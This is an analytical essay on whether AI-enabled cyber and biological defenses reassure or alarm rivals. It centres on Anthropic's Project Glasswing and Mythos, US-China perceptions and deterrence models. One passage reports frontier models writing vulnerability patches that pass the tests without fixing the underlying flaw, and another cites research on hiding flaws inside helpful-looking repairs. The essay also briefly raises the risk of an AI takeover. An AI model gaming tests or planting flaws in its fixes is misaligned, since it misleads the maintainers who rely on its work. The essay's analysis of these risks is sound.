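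Project Glasswing has run into the same problem. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record by early November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. Some of the findings were duplicates or mistakes, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

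This record probably makes defenders look slower than they are. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can count only the open-source findings, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own products quietly. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and Anthropic said in May that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Organizations with paid staff can move much faster. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2026, according to Pesoli and colleagues.

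AI may eventually do more of the repairs itself, but it still needs close supervision. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to fix six serious flaws, including Copy Fail. The models rarely closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved. They often closed only some routes, or wrote fixes that passed the tests without solving the underlying problem.

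Direct contests between AI attackers and defenders are more encouraging. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes 23 contests in which the defending systems fixed 54.3% of the flaws, while the attacking systems gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when the defenders also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion, as hospitals and power companies must. Some attacks also remain far cheaper than the defense against them. Research cited in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) found that hiding new flaws inside apparently helpful repairs cost about a thousandth as much as defending against it.

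There is much less evidence about costs in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An attacker would still need materials and laboratory skills, but a contagious disease spreads at no further cost to the attacker, so defense could cost far more than attack. The Cipher Brief recommends permanent vaccine factories and stockpiles of broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. These would also be useful in natural outbreaks, so the risk of an attack would not have to justify the whole expense.

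Cheap attacks make cyber defenses less provocative to a rival, though they harm everyone else. If Chinese hackers can cheaply regain access after the United States repairs its systems, the repairs barely weaken China's threat, and China doesn't need a conspicuous build-up. If defense becomes much cheaper than attack, as the National Academies think it might, China could lose a threat that it can't afford to restore, so AI defenses could alarm it more as they improve.

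Relative cost matters less to how a rival would view biological defenses. A contagious disease is a poor means of retaliation because it could easily spread back to the country that used it. The United States and China have both joined the treaty banning biological weapons, so neither can openly object to losing the ability to use them.

### Defenses that nobody can count

The ABM Treaty could limit the number of interceptors, and satellites could photograph the launchers and their large radars. Companies do most of the work on AI defenses, and much of it produces nothing that a satellite could photograph. In May 2026 Anthropic knew of 75 serious open-source flaws that programmers had fixed after it reported them, but only 65 of the fixes came with a public notice. It thought it had probably missed other fixes. A foreign inspector would have little chance of counting the fixes if the company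 that found the flaws cannot.

The American government would also find it hard to promise to limit its defenses. CSIS notes that private companies own most of the country's critical infrastructure and usually have no duty to cooperate with the government. A treaty that capped each country's software repairs would be absurd, because it would leave both countries' citizens exposed to criminals. Rehman observes that Cold War arms control depended on detailed knowledge of each side's arsenal, and that the growing role of private companies could make such knowledge harder to get.

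Quiet, gradual work, such as a bank updating its software, has the advantage of attracting little attention, as Soviet civil defense did while it seemed routine. But a rival that discovers such work late may be alarmed, as Americans were by the Soviet program in the 1970s.

Private ownership does not seem to reassure Chinese observers much. In June 2026 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, praised the United States as "astute" for creating Project Glasswing, although it was Anthropic's program. *Mutually assured disruption* (Shen, 2026) reported his complaint that American organizations could use the model to search for Chinese weaknesses while China could not even see it.

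It is unclear whether this difference makes AI defenses more or less provocative than nuclear ones. AI defenses are less conspicuous than shelters or interceptors, but a government that wants to reassure a rival has no simple number to give it.

### Faster change than either side can assess

American planners in the 1960s misjudged how many missiles the Soviet Union would have in a year or two, whereas planners today may misjudge what their own AI systems can do. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that AI models found less than 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. The National Academies warn that these abilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure them, and that no method of evaluating them is widely accepted.

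Rivals also have no reliable way to detect an AI breakthrough. In 1949 American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Rehman doubts that anything similar will reveal when a country has built superintelligence.

This uncertainty makes AI defenses more provocative. A government that cannot tell how good its rival's defenses are may prepare for the worst case. It may also fear losing its means of attack quickly. If a new model could expose most of the secret access that Chinese hackers have built over years, Chinese leaders in a crisis might feel they had to use that access before losing it. By contrast, Soviet leaders would have had years to respond to Nike-X.

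But rapid progress can also make a lead too short to exploit. In June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced its restricted model Mythos Preview, the Chinese company Zhipu released a free model called GLM-5.2. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that it performed roughly as well as Mythos Preview in targeted flaw-finding tests. Restrictions on access can also fail. According to Just Security, at least one group gained unauthorized access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

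The changes may also be less surprising than they seem. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, argues that the latest models follow long-term trends. It cites researchers who predicted in early 2025 that scores on a difficult programming test would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year, and they were largely right. If both governments can forecast progress that well, they have less reason to assume the worst. But China still couldn't use a forecast of test scores to work out which of its hackers' secret routes into American networks will be open next month.

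### What carries over

Despite these differences, Chinese observers have judged American AI partly by what it could do to them. In his September article, Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, although he gave no example of an attack. Anthropic had presented Mythos's first use as defensive, but The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* reports that officials in Beijing privately worry that the United States could turn the model into a cyber weapon.

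Zhou went further, calling Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and arguing that China needed an equivalent to deter the United States, much as nuclear powers deter each other. At about the same time, his company, 360, announced that it had developed one, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Zhou had a product to sell, so Chen's article is better evidence of what the government thinks. But 360's response is the kind McNamara would have predicted, since it adds to a competition without suggesting that anyone is about to attack.

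Chen and Zhou's reported objections concern a powerful model that can also find ways to attack. Neither is reported to have objected to American hospitals becoming harder to hack. This fits the view that rivals worry less about protection itself than about what else the same tools can do.

A defense can also free its owner to attack, even if nuclear weapons remain a threat. Suppose a government values victory in a limited war at 25. It expects cyberattacks to do harm of 30 and sees a small chance of a nuclear war that would do harm of 1,000. The table shows the total harm it expects before and after it builds defenses that cut the harm from cyberattacks to 10.

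| Chance of nuclear war | Expected harm without cyber defenses | Expected harm with them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 60 |
| 2% | 50 | 30 |
| 0.5% | 35 | 15 |

In the first two cases, the government stays out of the war with or without cyber defenses, because the nuclear risk alone is enough or nearly enough to deter it. In the last case, the defenses make the war worth fighting. Nuclear deterrence therefore makes cyber defenses harmless only if leaders believe a limited war has a real chance of becoming nuclear.

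Some AI defenses also work better for a country that strikes first. A software repair protects its owner equally well whoever starts the war, but isolation requires operators to disconnect before an attack arrives. A government planning an attack can give the order the night before, while the victim of a surprise attack may give it too late. A rival would have good reason to worry if American power companies and ports all disconnected during a crisis, just as American officials would have worried about an evacuation of Moscow.

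## When would resilience reassure a rival?

A country that falls behind in AI has less reason to start a war if it expects to stay safe and independent anyway. Mazarr built a strategy around this idea, called Resilient Equilibrium, which he offers as an alternative to MAIM. Under it, the United States and China would both become resilient enough that neither had to fear the other's next breakthrough.

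### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr's strategy has four parts. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, although Mazarr admits they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. The United States would learn as much as it could about Chinese AI, and get better at spotting AI systems that escape human control and at working out who was behind an attack. It would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its whole society more resilient, with much stronger cybersecurity, training for the public, and services that could keep running in a reduced form.

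Mazarr compares this resilience to a nuclear second-strike capability, because a country that could absorb an AI-enabled attack and hit back in several ways would give its attacker little hope of escaping retaliation.

The strategy depends on how quickly AI creates an advantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and advance much faster in some fields than others. He thinks biology and strategic decision-making, for example, are too complicated for even a very intelligent AI to transform quickly. Scientists would also have to test its discoveries, and factories would have to turn them into products. If he is right, no government will face a single moment when it has to attack or submit.

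Mazarr also claims that confidence does more than threats to avert a preventive war. The clearest version, in a summary he asked ChatGPT to write and then endorsed, refers to a country's confidence in what it knows, its technological position and the robustness of its society. This resembles Jervis's point that states able to survive a surprise attack can safely wait. But a government that feels safe may also take more risks, and its rival has to consider both possibilities.

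### Calming rivals or beating them?

Some advocates expect resilience both to reassure America's rivals and to help the United States defeat them. Brookings' *Why the US needs a total defense strategy based on resilience* calls building resilience "inherently a non-aggressive act" and predicts that it will make rivals less tempted to strike early. It also expects resilience to preserve American "freedom of action", make American promises to allies more believable, and leave the country better able to "endure and prevail" in a war. Kahn made a similar case for civil defense, but this argument would not reassure a Chinese planner thinking about Taiwan.

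These predictions could all be correct. A president whose country can withstand a cyberattack may be slower to panic in a crisis and also harder to deter from joining a war. Which effect is larger probably depends on the crisis.

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) presents resilience as a way to compete. He expects accidents and misuse to become a normal part of life with AI, so what a country gains from AI will depend on the benefits left after subtracting the damage. He describes the race to build advanced AI as a sprint, followed by a marathon in which countries use it. In his illustration, a runner-up that starts the marathon late but has 5% lower costs eventually overtakes the winner of the sprint.

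Resilience can decide the competition only if AI causes nearly as much harm as good, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, while accidents and misuse do 90 of harm to the winner and 5% less, or 85.5, to the runner-up. The winner then gains 10 a year and the runner-up 14.5, so a runner-up that starts three years late catches up within seven years of starting. If the winner suffered only 10 of harm a year, the same 5% reduction would leave the runner-up needing 540 years to catch up.

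According to the published summary of Jackson's paper, modest advantages in resilience could compound into "decisive competitive edges". That language could alarm a rival, but the argument is partly good news for a country that is behind. If that country can trail early and still win in the long run, it has less reason to attack the leader. Jackson also observes that neither the American AI Action Plan nor China's main AI policies treat managing AI risk as a source of national advantage. The competitive case for resilience seems to come mainly from researchers so far.

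Even Frelinger and Mueller, who do not aim to win the race, want resilience to give American leaders as many long-term options as possible, and a suspicious rival might wonder whether those options include dominance.

### Whose resilience matters?

Resilience can have opposite effects depending on which country has it. Suppose one country leads in AI and a rival is deciding whether to attack the leader's AI projects before it is too late. If the only alternative is never to attack, the rival attacks when

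**s × p × L > c**

Here s is the chance that the attack works, p is the chance that the leader would otherwise gain a large lead and exploit it, L is the loss the rival would suffer if that happened, and c is what the rival would lose by attacking, including through retaliation. Ellsberg's rule concerned a government that feared an imminent attack, whereas this one concerns a government that fears what another country may be able to do later.

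The figures in the table are illustrations, not estimates. In every row, attacking costs the rival 20.

| Who has protected what | s | p | L | s × p × L | Does the rival attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has protected anything | 0.8 | 0.3 | 100 | 24 | Yes |
| The rival has made its own society resilient | 0.8 | 0.3 | 50 | 12 | No |
| The leader has made its society resilient | 0.8 | 0.4 | 100 | 32 | Yes |
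| Both have made their societies resilient | 0.8 | 0.4 | 50 | 16 | No |
| The leader has finished hardening its AI projects | 0.4 | 0.3 | 100 | 12 | No |

The danger is lower when the rival is itself resilient, because the rival then has less to fear from the leader. It could protect its power grid from hacking and, as Delaney suggests, keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks. By this reasoning, the United States would be safer if Chinese infrastructure were harder to hack, even though American hackers might lose some access to it.

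But resilience could also reduce the harm the rival suffers from retaliation. If resilience halved both L and c, the rival would compare an expected gain of 12 with a cost of 10 and would still attack. Its resilience prevents war only if it protects the rival from the leader's dominance more than from the leader's retaliation. That is plausible between nuclear powers, because secure software and backup generators do not stop nuclear warheads.

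The effect of the leader's resilience is harder to judge. A leader with less to fear from retaliation may be more willing to exploit its advantage, which is why p rises to 0.4 in the table. Patell and Guest cite research that treats bomb shelters as a way for a state to signal its resolve. Shelters are expensive to build, but they reduce the harm a state suffers if it goes to war, which offsets some of the expense.

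The same resilience could also discourage an attack. Data centers need electricity, so a sturdier power grid would make them harder to disable. If that lowered s to 0.6 while p rose to 0.4, the rival's expected gain from attacking would be 24, the same as at the start. A resilient leader might also retaliate more reliably, which would raise c. If c rose above 32, the rival would hold back even if s stayed at 0.8.

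An increase in p from 0.3 to 0.4 is probably too large for most societal defenses, although plans to keep military bases and weapons factories running through a long war might justify it.

If both societies become resilient, the rival in the table no longer attacks, because its own protection outweighs the greater threat from the leader. This result depends on the size of each effect, and with p at 0.4, the rival must cut its potential loss by more than 37.5% before attacking stops being worthwhile. A rich leader could protect itself much faster than a poorer rival, leaving the rival more frightened than before.

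A rival's estimate of p also depends on three doubts. Patell and Guest point out that it might doubt whether AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten another country's survival. A rival that thought each of these about two-thirds likely, given the ones before it, would put p at roughly 0.3. If it came to think one of them was only 50% likely, p would fall to about 0.22, and its expected gain from attacking would fall to about 18. A little reassurance, perhaps from a promise of restraint that the rival only half believes, could therefore prevent an attack when the decision is close.

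In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that a leader that had already built very advanced AI might also attack others to preserve its advantage. A resilient follower would be a less attractive target, so its defenses could make both countries less likely to start a war.

### Why the construction period is dangerous

Hardening the leader's AI projects reduces the rival's expected gain from attacking to 12, but only once the work is finished. Until then, the gain is close to 24, and the rival can see that its chance to attack for that gain is disappearing.

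The rule above understates this danger because it compares attacking now with never attacking. A real government can also wait for more information. Suppose the rival will learn within a year whether p is 0.1 or 0.5, and thinks both are equally likely. The table shows its total expected loss from attacking now or waiting, including the harm from an attack and the remaining risk that the leader will dominate it.

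| Rival's choice | If the leader's projects stay exposed | If the leader finishes hardening them within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 26 | 26 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 20 | 30 |

If the projects stay exposed, the rival does better by waiting. The news has an even chance of being good, in which case the rival never needs to attack, and if the news is bad, it can attack then. But if the leader is about to finish its defenses, waiting is worse than attacking now, because an attack next year would probably fail. The rival therefore starts a war, even though the danger might have turned out to be small.

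This is a serious objection to fortifying AI projects late in a race, although leaving them exposed might not bring lasting peace either, since there would still be a 50% chance that the rival in the example would attack a year later. The objection implies that the order in which countries build their defenses matters. If the rival's own resilience had already halved L, it would lose only 15 by never attacking, compared with 23 by attacking now. The leader could then harden its projects without provoking an attack.

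Hardening can also slow the leader down. Delaney observes that the time, effort and money needed to defend American AI projects might let China catch up. If this reduced L from 100 to 60, the rival would lose 18 by never attacking, compared with about 24 by attacking now, so the construction period would be safe. An American government that wanted its bunkers to preserve a large lead would be unlikely to welcome the slowdown.

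Ordinary societal defenses can create a milder version of the same problem. Brookings argues that patient fortification reduces the pressure on rivals to use their weapons or lose them. That is reasonable once the defenses are in place, but until then China may feel pressed to use its hidden access to American networks before losing it. The consequences would probably be less severe than those of an attack on AI projects, because losing a way into a power company does not threaten China's survival.

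Hardening may also fail to stop attackers with little to lose. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller warns that such an attacker may try even if it will probably fail. If a rival loses only 2 by attempting covert sabotage and has a 10% chance of success, its expected gain is 3, so it still tries. Better ways of tracing attacks would help by raising the attacker's expected loss, and Mueller sees no strategic downside to them.

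A rival might also expect some larger attacks to do it little harm. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman suggest that a rival might expect to keep a limited attack on data centers or chip factories from becoming a wider war. Both sides would want to avoid nuclear conflict, so the rival could not be certain that the leader would retaliate with nuclear weapons. A government that underestimates c in this way might attack even if the leader's defenses are good.

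### Gradual or sudden change?

Resilient Equilibrium works best when change is slow and moving first brings no lasting advantage. Slow change gives both countries time to build defenses and makes a small lead less frightening. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, finds that such an attack is most likely if leaders expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever moves first, according to the newsletter Import AI.

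Recent experience suggests that leads can be short. Besides Zhipu's GLM-5.2, Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) lists a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, as similar in ability to Anthropic's Mythos. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time. They think uncertainty about how long a lead will last would discourage the leading power from dramatic action.

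Delaney points out that even if China had the same models as the United States, its shortage of computing power might keep it behind. A country with far more chips could run many more copies of a model and use them to build the next model.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the possibility of sudden change more seriously than Mazarr does. They think that AI systems may already be starting to speed up research on their successors. In a 2023 survey they cite, more than half of the AI experts saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI surpassing people at most tasks. Opinions from 2023 are weak evidence about the pace of AI now, but they show that Mazarr's gradual path is far from a consensus view.

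A slow transition would give governments more time to prepare, but also more chances to misread each other. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same RAND collection, argues that the greatest risk of miscalculation comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is to a breakthrough, and she thinks faster and more open development might be safer. The intelligence gathering that Mazarr emphasizes would partly address this concern, although governments could still disagree about what a new model will make possible.

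For now, the two governments seem fairly calm. Mazarr writes that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. This only weakly supports his strategy, because neither country is very resilient yet. Another explanation, from Rendall and colleagues, is that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. If so, convincing evidence of it could quickly change their minds.

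### Could a lead be too large for resilience to matter?

Resilience may be useless against a vastly more capable country. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. In the earlier example, if a rival's best defenses reduced L only from 100 to 95, it would still attack, with an expected gain of 22.8. Mazarr himself accepts that a single, profound threshold could force a government to confront strategic defeat.

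One reply is Fearon's view that nuclear deterrence would survive even very advanced AI, so a nuclear power would not have to match the leader's AI to avoid conquest. He also expects an AI system's ideas to take time to reach military use, because people or robots would still have to build new weapons and learn to use them. If he is right, a country that fell far behind could lose money and influence without losing its independence, so L would be much smaller than its leaders might fear.

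This is a good answer to the claim that resilience must fail whenever one country has much better AI. It is less convincing if AI can eventually find and destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons, and a worried government might not wait to find out whether it can. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would readily go to war over apparently harmless research, but they think one might risk nuclear war if its rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. Resilience is therefore most useful when a country's lead frightens its rival but the rival could still survive it.

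A rival may also fear that the leader will lose control of its own AI. Delaney notes that a takeover by an American AI system would be no better for China than American dominance. Fear of such a takeover would give China reason to attack even if it trusted the American government completely. Mazarr's plans for resilience include better control of AI systems, which would reassure such a rival more than a sturdier power grid would.

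## Can a defensive AI program be told from an offensive one?

Resilience can reassure a rival only if the rival recognizes it as resilience. That is fairly easy with a vaccine stockpile but much harder with software security, because people who repair a system and people who attack it begin with the same work. Several governments have faced this problem since April 2026 because of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders an AI model that finds software flaws.

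An honest government also gains less from its honesty when rivals cannot see its work clearly. Suppose 10 of every 100 flaw-finding programs are secretly offensive, and foreign analysts misjudge 20% of each kind. They will clear 74 programs as defensive, including 2 offensive ones, so a cleared program has less than a 3% chance of being offensive. If they misjudge 40%, they will clear 58 programs, including 4 offensive ones, and the chance rises to 7%. They will also wrongly accuse 36 defensive programs instead of 18.

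### Why security work looks like attack

Jervis thought the clearest defensive weapon was one that could keep an enemy out but could not enter the enemy's territory. A fort meets that test. Anti-aircraft missiles seem to meet it too, because they can only hit planes that come within range, but they can also support an attack. Jervis pointed out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses that covered the battlefield.

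Knowledge of a software flaw fails the test because both countries run the same software. A defender who finds a possible flaw has to show that it is real and serious, and the most convincing proof is a working attack. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built one against wolfSSL, a security program used by billions of devices. A criminal could have used it to forge the certificates that browsers check to confirm that a bank's website is genuine. Until the maintainers fixed the flaw, the attack would have been as useful to a spy agency as to a repair team.

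Engineers cannot easily remove the offensive uses of this ability. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the security expert Katie Moussouris said that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

The cybersecurity scholar Ben Buchanan described a related problem in his 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. A government that wants warning of cyberattacks has good reason to break into a rival's networks and see what its hackers are preparing. If the rival discovers the intruders, it cannot easily tell whether they came to watch or to prepare an attack, because the same access serves both purposes. Attackers often need to get in long before they do any damage, so waiting to find out is risky. The rival may break into the other country's networks for its own warning, which alarms that country in the same way.

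Lohn examines several propositions that fit this account. One is that a cyberattack is a "lesser included case" of espionage, meaning that a spy with good access already has much of what an attacker needs. The target can still reveal an intrusion's purpose. American officials concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage partly because it targeted water and power companies, which hold few secrets worth stealing. Misreading an intrusion's purpose may also do only limited harm. Lohn cites Jervis and Jason Healey's suggestion that hacking can act as a "pressure release valve" between rivals.

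Buchanan's dilemma concerns intrusions into other countries' networks, so it does not apply to a hospital that updates its own computers. Glasswing falls in between. Its members search their own code and code that everybody shares, so they do not need to enter a Chinese network, but what they learn could help somebody else enter one.

### Who could use the model?

Anthropic chose the original members, which included Amazon Web Services, Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the bank JPMorganChase and several security companies, besides the companies already mentioned. CSIS reports that Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for using the model, and that the American government could test it too. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a second group of about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, which joined in June.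 The company estimated that for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Chinese companies had little chance of joining. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, citing American national security, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

In mid-June 2026 the American government also intervened, using export controls to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two weeks later it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic cleared to release Mythos AI to 100 US firms* (2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and institutions. The government worried that military intelligence agencies in China,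 Russia and elsewhere might misuse such models. In October, Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reported that Anthropic had merged Glasswing with its program for vetting security professionals and created three levels of access.

A membership list full of banks and waterworks suggests defense. However, Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs many American spying operations, was already testing Mythos by May. The NSA also protects American government systems, so the tests could be for defense or offense, but a Chinese analyst would be unlikely to assume they were for defense.

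### The gap between finding and fixing

An attacker could use a flaw that has been found but not fixed, so a foreign military would want to know how many of these Glasswing has found. The public figures cover only open-source software. The table shows them as of 2 November 2026, based on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

| Stage | Number |
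|---|---|
| Possible flaws that AI had flagged | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside experts had checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those experts had confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic listed as reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that Anthropic listed as fixed | 217 |

The last figure is probably too low. VulnCheck found 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic, about twice as many as the company listed as fixed. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) listed 629 confirmed fixes for the 5,087 reported flaws, which still leaves nearly 4,500 without one. According to the same article, Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The two counts measure different things, but a suspicious outsider could easily conclude that Americans were repairing their own systems first.

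There are innocent reasons why flaws stay unfixed. The serious ones Mythos Preview found took two weeks to fix on average in the spring, and many maintainers are overworked volunteers. But a Chinese planner looking at the same figures sees that an American company knows of thousands of flaws in software that Chinese companies also use. He cannot tell whether anyone has passed the list to the NSA. He may also remember that the NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and used it for spying. The NSA's tool for exploiting that flaw leaked in 2017, and hackers used it in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted computers around the world, including in China and Russia.

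Even a nearly perfect record of repairs would not show that a program is purely defensive. If a program found 10,000 serious flaws and its government wanted to keep 20 of them as weapons, its engineers could fix the other 99.8% and still hand over all 20. Outsiders who counted the published repairs would have no way to count the flaws that were kept.

Secrecy makes the program look worse, though a well-meaning defender would also keep many flaws secret. CSIS complains that Anthropic did not publish most of what Mythos found, which left other networks open to attack. But publishing the flaws before anyone had fixed them would have helped criminals. Anthropic also bound its partners to confidentiality at first, but later let them share their findings publicly, as ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports.

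Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) will cut the usual wait before publishing software flaws from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. If a program reports 1,000 serious flaws a month and maintainers fix none early, about 3,000 are secret at any time under a 90-day limit, compared with about 1,000 under a 30-day limit. The policy allows exceptions for software that takes longer to repair, including some that runs critical infrastructure. The company admits it has kept some serious flaws secret past its existing 90-day limit.

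The reason for the change may matter more to a rival than the deadlines do. Anthropic says that when one AI model can find a flaw, another model is increasingly likely to find it too. VulnCheck's figures are consistent with this, showing that the number of findings Anthropic marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, although a change in record-keeping could explain part of such a sudden jump.

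Keeping software flaws secret becomes a bad strategy if rivals keep finding the same ones. Suppose a secret flaw is worth 10 units to a spy agency if no rival finds it, but its country loses 30 if a rival does. Keeping the secret is worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery is below 25%. As that chance rises, even a government with aggressive plans has more reason to repair its own software. Repairs then reveal less about a government's intentions, though they still reduce the number of flaws it can use as weapons.

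### What did Chinese officials object to?

No government appears to have publicly called Project Glasswing a threat, but Chinese officials have objected to Mythos, the model behind it. In early August, Bloomberg reported that the officials privately feared the model and had asked why Anthropic would not let China use it for normal purposes. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* adds that they were considering a list of countermeasures. Several outlets repeated the story, but all of it comes from one report based on unnamed sources.

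The clearest public statement is the September article by Chen, China's minister of state security. Chen wrote that some "countries and organizations" could now find large numbers of flaws, link them into attack routes and carry out complex hacking tasks automatically (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). His warning was about what models like Mythos could do, so it would have applied equally if Anthropic had given Mythos only to hospitals.

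Other Chinese criticism was about competition and control. On 30 August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, said that talks on AI should separate "genuine security threats" from "mere technological competition". It accused Claude of covertly monitoring users and said Washington wanted China to accept rules that American companies had helped to write. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that, two weeks later, China's foreign ministry criticized the head of Anthropic for urging the United States to curb Chinese AI. These complaints would probably have come up even without Glasswing.

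Distrust of Anthropic extends beyond officials. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a popular post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves and leave everyone else with feeble versions. He particularly did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. For someone with that fear, limiting a powerful model to approved defenders is part of the problem, even though Anthropic presented it as a safety measure.

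China has responded by building similar tools. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that security companies and state universities were expanding both their defensive and their offensive abilities. They may have been reacting to a perceived threat, but being cut off from a useful product and seeing a chance to sell a replacement probably explain part of the response as well. Constantin's *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (2026) reports that Sakana AI of Tokyo launched an alternative at about the same time as 360 in Beijing. Japan, a US ally, had no reason to fear an American cyberattack.

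### Does it help that Anthropic is a private company?

Patell and Guest give the example, from a 2025 study by Xiao, of Chinese military researchers who saw Google DeepMind's work as evidence of American state power. The researchers may have assumed that American companies relate to their government as Chinese companies do, which must by law help the state's intelligence agencies when asked.

That reading is partly right for Mythos. The NSA tested the model, and from June the American government decided who could have its successor. But Anthropic wanted to expand access abroad and the government stopped it, which shows that their aims differed. A careful Chinese analyst should conclude that the American government could probably use such a model if it wanted to, but not that it had directed the project from the beginning.

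American and British officials draw similar conclusions about China. Since 2021 China has required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within two days. Beijing presents this as a security rule, but Western analysts suspect that it lets Chinese spies see flaws before they are fixed. In November 2026 Britain's cyber security agency said that China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the claim a smear and asked for new rules under the United Nations.

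The United States and China have each given the other grounds for suspicion. In November 2025 Anthropic accused Beijing of using Claude to automate parts of a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. Axios observed that neither country can easily call for restraint while both are testing how well leading models can attack.

### Russia and the excluded allies

Russia's official view of Glasswing is unclear, but its spies seem to have made use of American AI. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that a group with apparent ties to Russia's foreign intelligence service had used Claude in a campaign against more than 20 organizations, including government and defense bodies. Excluding a country from a program therefore does not prevent its hackers from using the company's other models.

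Some allies lost access too. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was invited to join Glasswing but learned after the American government intervened that it would not get access, according to ifeng's *Anthropic走出危机？* (2026), a Chinese-language article that relays Bloomberg's reporting. The article also says that the White House contacted Anthropic about an existing partner, SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, shortly before the restrictions.

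These cases separate resentment at being excluded from fear of attack, which are hard to tell apart in China. European officials had reason to resent losing a tool that could protect their networks, but little reason to think the United States would use it to attack Europe. If Beijing's main complaint is also about exclusion, wider access would help. If it fears attack, access would let Chinese companies fix more flaws, but American hackers would still have the model.

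### The same problem in biology

Biological defense research has raised the same suspicions for decades. The treaty banning biological weapons allows countries to keep dangerous agents for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so the same vial can be legal or illegal depending on why a country has it. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built an enormous weapons program, much of it within a research organization that posed as civilian.

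American defensive work has looked suspicious as well. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, built a small germ factory from parts anybody could buy, and planned to produce a strain of anthrax that might defeat vaccines. Officials said they needed to understand what an enemy could do. Their explanation was plausible, but the United States would have condemned another country for doing the same work in secret.

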